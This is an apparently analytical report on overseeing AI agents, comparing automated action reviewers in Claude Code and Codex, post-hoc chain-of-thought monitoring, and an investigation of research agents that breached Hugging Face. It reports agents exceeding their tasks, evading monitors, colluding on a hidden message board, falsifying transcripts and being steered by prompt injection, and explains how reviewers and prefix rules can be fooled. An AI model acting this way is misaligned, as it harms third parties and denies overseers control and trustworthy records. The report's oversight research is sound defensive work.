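*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) studied four periods in early 2011 when ClueBot NG stopped working. The time taken to undo bad edits almost doubled. Volunteers and other tools eventually undid the damage, so the bot's main contribution was speed.

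In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021), TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker compared edits scoring just above a threshold for highlighting with edits scoring just below it. Since these edits are almost equally suspicious, any difference in how people treat them should come from the highlighting. Volunteers undid highlighted edits more often, especially those by established editors, whom people might otherwise trust. Other editors were also less likely to reverse these decisions, which suggests that volunteers weren't simply undoing whatever the machine highlighted. But edits just below the threshold received less attention even though they were almost as suspicious.

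Wikipedia's system is most like the notify tier. A volunteer can undo a bad edit in seconds, readers also notice mistakes, and editors don't have to wait for a reviewer. The system is good evidence that machine scores can direct the attention of many people who share a queue, but much weaker evidence about how to handle actions that need a decision before they happen.

### Where sorting fails

Sorting treats each action separately, but several actions can cause harm together. A coding agent might read a password file to test a login, include the password in a test log, and upload the log to an approved site. An office agent that needs approval for payments above $500 could make twenty payments of $490, a total of $9,800, without asking. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time and across components, so checks have to consider whole sequences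 of actions.

A system can do this by keeping a record of what an agent has already done. For example, once the agent has read a password, any later upload could need approval. Li and colleagues suggest research into access rules that limit the total risk an agent may accumulate. Such rules would catch the twenty payments, but a running total also causes false alarms. If each action has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, a run of 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance, so a strict limit would stop every long task. Memory can also fail, and Anthropic describes how false information can enter an agent's stored notes and influence an action long after any check on the original source.

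A wrong risk score can put a dangerous action in the lowest tier, where agents act without human review. Organisations therefore need to check random samples from that tier. Attackers also have an incentive to get harmful actions classified as low risk. For example, some tools carry labels that indicate to the agent whether an action is destructive, and a dishonest supplier could label a destructive tool harmless.

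Tiers can also loosen as the workload grows. When reviewers fall behind, the quickest fix is to move a common type of action from approve to notify. A record of harmless approvals can justify this only if it is very long. If 500 actions have caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. An organisation would need about 15,000 actions without harm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, the point at which a perfect reviewer was worth $2 in the previous section.

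A record of approvals is even weaker evidence if nobody read the requests. Li and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from users' past approvals when to ask. A system that learned from people who approve 97% of prompts might learn to hardly ever ask. Many Claude Code users have written very broad allow-rules, which suggests that people loosen their own settings in much the same way. *AgenticOS* would at least make the change visible, since it records who gave each approval, what it covered, and which version of the policy applied.

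### What companies told US officials

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, asking how to measure and improve the security of agents. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count over 80 substantive replies. Respondents commonly asked for human approval to depend on an action's risk. One was Docusign, which makes software for signing contracts and warned that an agent could renew a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

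Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In a paper submitted by Perplexity, an AI search company that also sells agents, Li and colleagues propose that users set their own risk threshold. Users would review only the actions above it and receive periodic summaries of the rest. Li and colleagues also want at least one layer of fixed rules that applies regardless of the model's output.

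Anthropic wants agents to flag actions that are hard to undo or have a large impact, even when the user's instructions could be read as permitting them. Its examples are deleting a live database, deleting files in bulk and messaging a large mailing list. It would still require approval for individual actions where that is useful, but expects oversight to shift towards reviewing plans and letting the agent ask when it is unsure.

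The three companies largely agree about which actions deserve approval but differ about who should decide. Perplexity's threshold would suit users who know the risks, but many may not know what a sensible threshold is. Anthropic relies more on the model and the product, and admits that a model often lacks the context to judge whether an action matters in a particular company. For example, a command to delete a database looks the same whether the database holds test data or the company's only customer list.

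All three companies sell agents and benefit when those agents stop less often. Anthropic says that requiring approval for every action would remove much of the efficiency gain. Their recommendations are plausible, but neither Perplexity nor Anthropic presents a test of whether reviewers catch more dangerous actions when they see only the selected ones.

The answers could matter even if NIST publishes only voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Lam expect a published standard to become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. A company whose agent renewed a contract by mistake might then have to explain in court why the renewal wasn't in the tier that requires human approval.

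## Can an automated reviewer take over the routine decisions?

Claude Code and Codex can send actions that are too risky to run unchecked to an automated reviewer instead of waiting for a person. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex about a month later. The two systems differ in which actions they review and what the reviewer can read. Both companies have published error rates, which are easy to misread.

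### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, an example from Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. A project may have some branches on the user's computer and others on a server that colleagues share.

The agent starts by listing the branches, which auto mode allows without review because listing changes nothing. Auto mode would also let the agent edit files in the project folder without review, since the user can check and reverse those edits through version control. The agent then tries to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a pattern. Auto mode sends commands like this to the automated reviewer, along with web requests and changes to files outside the project.

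The reviewer first runs a fast filter that gives only a yes-or-no decision on whether to block the command, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Here it would block the irreversible deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

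The agent then gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user what they meant. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user has to answer a permission prompt. Approving the action resumes auto mode. If the reviewer fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

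Auto mode ignores the very broad allow-rules that many users have written, because those rules would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the reviewer. Narrow rules still apply, but Anthropic warns that even these can let a destructive option through unreviewed. It offers a setting that sends nearly every typed command to the reviewer.

Subagents need extra checks because they get their instructions from another agent, so a task the user never requested can look like a user's request. The reviewer examines the task before the subagent starts, each action while it works, and its whole record at the end. If the reviewer finds a problem at the end, it only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

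Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview for teams and recommended using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default on individual and team plans on August 14. According to a check dated November 12 in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use a special configuration for health data. Unattended runs started by a script begin in manual mode. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. The safety data it published with the announcement covers only Claude Code.

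### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

AWS recommends showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning. Anthropic withholds that reasoning from Claude Code's automated reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the exact text of a command. The reviewer doesn't receive what the agent wrote about those actions or what they returned, such as the contents of a web page.

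Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the reviewer's input because an agent can argue persuasively for an action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier. Removing the results protects the reviewer from prompt injection, since instructions hidden in a web page never reach it. Those instructions can still reach the agent, so a separate scan checks for them first and adds a warning if it finds any.

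Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. When the reviewer received the agent's messages and the results, it got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either test.

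This protection leaves the reviewer with less context. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job called abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Later versions supply some of the missing facts from other sources. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the reviewer, so the agent can't slant it.

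### The trade-off between the two stages

Anthropic tested the original reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on real actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

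The reasoning stage examines only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions the filter missed. Adding it can therefore raise the miss rate but not lower it. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would catch about nine and raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the reasoning stage would cut the false alarms to about 40 and raise precision from about 1% to 17%, but it would also reduce the number of dangerous actions caught to about eight.

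A stricter filter would also have reduced the false alarms, but it would have missed many more dangerous actions. The filter's two error rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9, at which a threshold strict enough for 0.4% false alarms would miss about 41% of the dangerous actions. With the reasoning stage, d′ is about 3.6 and the miss rate is 17%, so reasoning seems to help the model tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. This calculation is only approximate because it combines rates from different sets of actions.

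A false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if it stopped the work, because the agent usually finds another route. But at a false alarm rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would use up the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Without the reasoning stage, a long session would keep returning to permission prompts, which auto mode is meant to avoid.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the reviewer to catch too.

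In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer would treat this as consent to a command that overwrote the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

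The current rules are stricter about consent. According to Anthropic, a general request to clean up a repository doesn't authorise overwriting its history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does, because it names the action. Such an approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, including the one on sending private data outside, stay in place whatever the user writes, so a user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These changes address the main cause of the misses, but Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include a repeat of the test on real overeager actions, so it's unclear how much they helped.

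### How Codex's Auto-review works

Codex starts in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a permitted folder and run commands there without review, but has no internet access by default. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when an action needs to leave the sandbox, the agent requests approval and a separate Codex agent answers in place of the user. The action runs if the reviewer approves it; otherwise, the main agent has to find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask.

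This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It can read the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant actions with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only lookups, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where the name abc123 came from, but it is also exposed to the justifications and planted instructions that Anthropic filters out. Neither company reports testing the two designs on the same cases.

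Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

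| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, while Auto-review did so for three. OpenAI says Auto-review generally cuts interruptions by a factor of about 200, but notes that the numbers depend on the task and the sandbox's settings.

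The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or whether the seven refusals were right, so Trębacz and colleagues used separate tests to measure error rates. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in the main attack categories, or 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were cases the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

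OpenAI measured false alarms by running the reviewer on requests that its own users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. But people approve nearly everything, sometimes without reading it, as Trębacz and colleagues themselves point out. Dangerous actions that the user should have refused may therefore be among both the 0.9% that the reviewer didn't approve and the 99.1% that it did.

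### Why the error rates can't be compared

It is tempting to line up the companies' miss rates and look for a winner.

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, spring 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode, spring 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

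The same version of auto mode missed three times as many real overeager actions as synthetic leaks. That gap is larger than the gap between the companies. Real overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible steps towards what the user wants. Someone who writes a dangerous case for a test will probably make the danger more obvious. The commands in the August study with 1,053 testers were clearly dangerous by design, so the 89% catch rate in that study doesn't show that auto mode has improved since spring, when it caught 83%.

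The reviewers also ran on different models, with Auto mode using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in spring and now Sonnet 5 by default, and Auto-review using GPT-5.4 at a low level of reasoning. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better reviewers. The false alarm rates aren't comparable either, because Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of real actions in general and OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of approved requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused only 0.07% of all actions.

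### Later hardening and outside tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed but let through about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these unseen attacks, the new one missed about 8%, so most of the improvement extended to them. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

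Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on versions of both products from July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

These results are better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. With the permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent on the Claude models, and a reviewer that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was protecting a much more vulnerable agent.

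Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic, which makes the test more credible. But it connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Zero successes is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeating a scenario ten times doesn't test ten different attacks, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. Weeks later, Rehberger reported attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, though he cautioned that his samples were small (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

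Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the spring version on requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let 81% of the dangerous actions through. About 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. Among the 160 actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It blocked dangerous actions about as often as harmless ones, so its d′ on these tasks was about zero.

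Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks. Their test isolates ambiguous requests, where a person has the clearest advantage. The user knows what they meant, and no model can reliably work that out from the words alone. Asking the user to clarify before starting might prevent more of these errors than a better reviewer would.

Other misses occur because the command's text doesn't show what it would do to the files, which is a problem for human reviewers too. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. On another 102 tasks, in which the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference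 of nine tasks that could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so these results concern auto mode's design more than the product people use. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues left out Codex because its default sandbox would have kept most of the harmful actions from reaching its reviewer.

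Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy with no internet access. It records what the command changed and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

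Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that read the whole conversation without the report let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Without it, the reviewer prevented harm only by blocking most tasks, harmless or not. Wu and colleagues built both the second set of tasks and the system that does best on it, and neither set includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it wouldn't help with an email or a payment.

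### When is the switch an improvement?

One advantage of an automated reviewer is consistency, since it didn't get worse over a session as Anthropic's testers did. Another is that it interrupts people much less. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. She describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning, though no one would have been awake to answer permission prompts.

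Whether an automated reviewer makes someone safer depends on what they did before. For users who used to turn off permission checks, any dangerous action the reviewer stops is a gain. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". By Anthropic's spring figures, such a person would have to catch more than 83% of real overeager actions to do better than the reviewer. No group of people in the studies covered earlier came close to that, though none of those studies used the same actions. On tasks as ambiguous as those of Ji and colleagues, a person would need to catch only about 30% to do better.

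The comparison also assumes agents do the same amount of work either way. Anthropic's testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. If agents in auto mode also attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous actions, as much harm would get through as before. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which is a far smaller increase. But agents' work at Anthropic has grown about eightfold within a year, and removing the prompts removes one of the limits on it.

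An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can lose a user's instructions. If a user writes "don't push" early in a session, auto mode treats this as a reason to block any later attempt to send code to the shared server. Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and advises users who need certainty to write a fixed rule. The study with 1,053 testers wouldn't have detected this problem, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user had said.

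Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic, since a reviewer that judges only actions can stop a harmful one however well the agent hides its reasons. That works only if the action looks harmful, and a reviewer closely related to the agent may overlook the same things the agent does.

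Both companies therefore present the automated reviewer as one protection among several, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users can add rules that always require a permission prompt for certain commands, even in auto mode. These rules match only the beginning of a command, so the same command written differently can run without triggering the prompt. Anthropic suggests checking the command's full text for anyone who needs stricter enforcement.

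The customers Vorwerck interviewed already divide the work this way. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads each comment on a colleague's code before the agent sends it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most. The Gusto engineer relies on the same kind of manual approval that failed so often in Anthropic's study, but he chooses when to use it and knows that a mistake would damage a real system.

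## What can review after the fact catch?

In an earlier example, a coding agent leaked a password through a series of steps that each looked harmless. Someone who reads the log afterwards can see the steps in order and notice that the password has left the company. The review also doesn't make anyone wait, so users have less reason to switch it off.

But review after the fact prevents harm only when:

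time to flag + time in the queue + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

Suppose an agent starts copying a customer database to an outside server, which takes three hours. A monitor checks the log every 30 minutes, the alert waits 20 minutes, the reviewer needs 15 minutes, and stopping the agent takes 5. The copying then ends within 70 minutes, with about 60% of the data not yet copied. If the agent instead deletes the database in one second, review of the log comes too late to prevent it and can only prompt someone to restore a backup, if there is one.

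### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI reviews what its employees' coding agents do after the fact. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, from March 2026, a model reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and higher-severity cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

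IT Brief Australia reports the results of the first five months:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs the monitor read | tens of millions |
| Conversations with moderate-severity alerts | about 1,000, many from deliberate tests |
| Real conversations at the highest severity level | 0 |

OpenAI's safety and security teams then investigated the moderate cases. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, and each conversation counts as one run, between 0.001% and 0.005% of runs reached these teams. Many of the alerts came from tests, so the share with real misbehaviour was smaller.

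A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the roughly 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's system passes to people. This may be a coincidence, but if both companies set their thresholds to produce a manageable number of cases, the number of alerts reflects how much their staff can review more than how often agents misbehave.

The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get past monitoring and agents that called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. In one case, an agent that had been asked "What is the time" hundreds of times began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion, while a reader of the post thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. Someone who saw only the last reply would probably have taken it for a plain attack on the user. The full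 log makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't show why the agent replied that way.

### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and found others that they hadn't reported. This sounds like a catch rate of 100%, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, and a monitor will probably notice those cases too. In this invented example, 100 incidents occur and most of them are subtle:

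| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Employees report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Monitor flags | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The monitor flags all ten incidents that employees reported and finds 18 more, yet it misses 72% of all incidents. Even if the reports were a fair sample of them, ten is so few that catching every one would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 26%.

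A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* asked how the monitor performs against attacks designed to evade it. The OpenAI employee who had shared the post replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that its chain of thought would probably reveal it. That argument is reasonable as long as models write their plans down, but it doesn't apply to damage an agent does by mistake, because there is no plan to find. To estimate the miss rate, people would have to check a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag.

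### Eight days from breach to alert

The 99.9% figure applied only to coding work. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in research runs, which tested how well models could exploit software flaws.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

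Nearly all of this was recorded. The messages were stored on one of OpenAI's own servers, and the transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, in which many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

People and security tools noticed parts of the activity several times. The times below are in UTC.

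| Date | What was noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to a test run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a server outage | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the server offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
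| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days later, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion, and concerned what the agents were doing to OpenAI rather than to Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned they had already been revoked.

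Hugging Face was much faster, but it still took about two days to shut the agents out. During that time, the agents went from running code on a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A reviewer who read the logs once a day could easily have missed that whole period. Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face acted. A large group stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, so detection was only part of the reason the attack ended.

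The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders identified the test run behind it and saw that agents were using a server as a message board, but they let the run continue. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

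Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that started later. But if someone had recognised the message board as a danger, OpenAI would have had a good reason to look for a new one when testing resumed.

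### Monitoring sequences, and stopping by default

Sequences of actions matter especially here because the agents left messages by creating folders on the shared server, which their ordinary permissions allowed. One new folder is harmless, so a reviewer who approved folders one at a time would have little reason to refuse any of them. A reviewer can see the danger only by reading the messages in the folder names and looking at how other agents respond to them.

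Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The monitors check reasoning, individual actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is building a way to end test runs automatically when nobody responds.

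On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, starting at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Under the new targets, responders should have paused the runs by about 13:00, assuming they could stop them at once.

The new default may matter more than the speed. In June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but now they would have to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false. If most alerts are false, as they were in the first section's example, the rule will stop many runs needlessly. Responders who are often paged for false alerts may also begin to declare alerts false after a quick look, which would restore the old default in practice.

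OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed what they were doing at length. But the company improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so it is judging the monitor on a case it already knew. The result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different kind of attack, or how many harmless runs it would flag.

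### Using AI to read the logs

After Hugging Face learned of the intrusion, it had to work out what the attacking agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents read the full log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

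Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should check beforehand that its model will process the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues had far more to read, with roughly 1,300 transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long (a token is about three quarters of a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

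The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every part of every transcript for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rate each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Another AI agent read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the others, then wrote a report. The investigators read the reports and checked selected passages themselves. They ran twelve such searches on the full set of transcripts.

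A review can only catch activity in the transcripts it covers. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for known signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The larger set came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To check that set, an AI agent tried to find who had written each of 100 random messages from the board, and it found the likely author of 99. This is good evidence that few agents were missing, though it doesn't show that anyone interpreted their transcripts correctly.

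Search results also depend on what investigators look for. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. After the investigators came across examples, they searched specifically for tampering and found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Even that search missed some cases they already knew about. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the monitors read a different record.

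The AI agents that did the reading also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent gave a malicious code change an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to check, it replied that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

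Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They saw no specific sign of this but were not confident they would have noticed it.

The reports were also too long for the investigators to review fully. Using AI had made it possible to search the logs, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days. The investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches, including the one on evading security checks.

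Despite these weaknesses, reviewers can use stored logs to answer questions that nobody thought to ask during the run. OpenAI found afterwards that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents turned to the board mainly when they were stuck. Reviewers would not have seen this pattern by approving or refusing individual actions. Removing these tasks before the next test might prevent more trouble than adding another alert.

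The outside investigation did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The detection times above therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account, although CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, helped validate key findings. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions METR had proposed earlier, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has said a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

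## Do several AI reviewers judge better than one?

Anthropic's automated reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's August study. A second or third reviewer might have stopped some of them, and AI reviewers are cheap enough that an organisation could assign several to every risky action. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the reviewers make different mistakes.

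### What a vote gains

Suppose three reviewers each judge 80% of actions correctly and err independently, so that knowing one is wrong about an action doesn't help predict whether the others are. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. The majority would be right 94.2% of the time with five such reviewers and 98.0% with nine.

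In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem. If voters choose between two options, vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse.

That second case can occur even when reviewers are good on average. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested, auto mode's reviewer caught about 30% of the dangerous actions. Three independent reviewers with that catch rate, deciding by majority vote, would catch about 21%.

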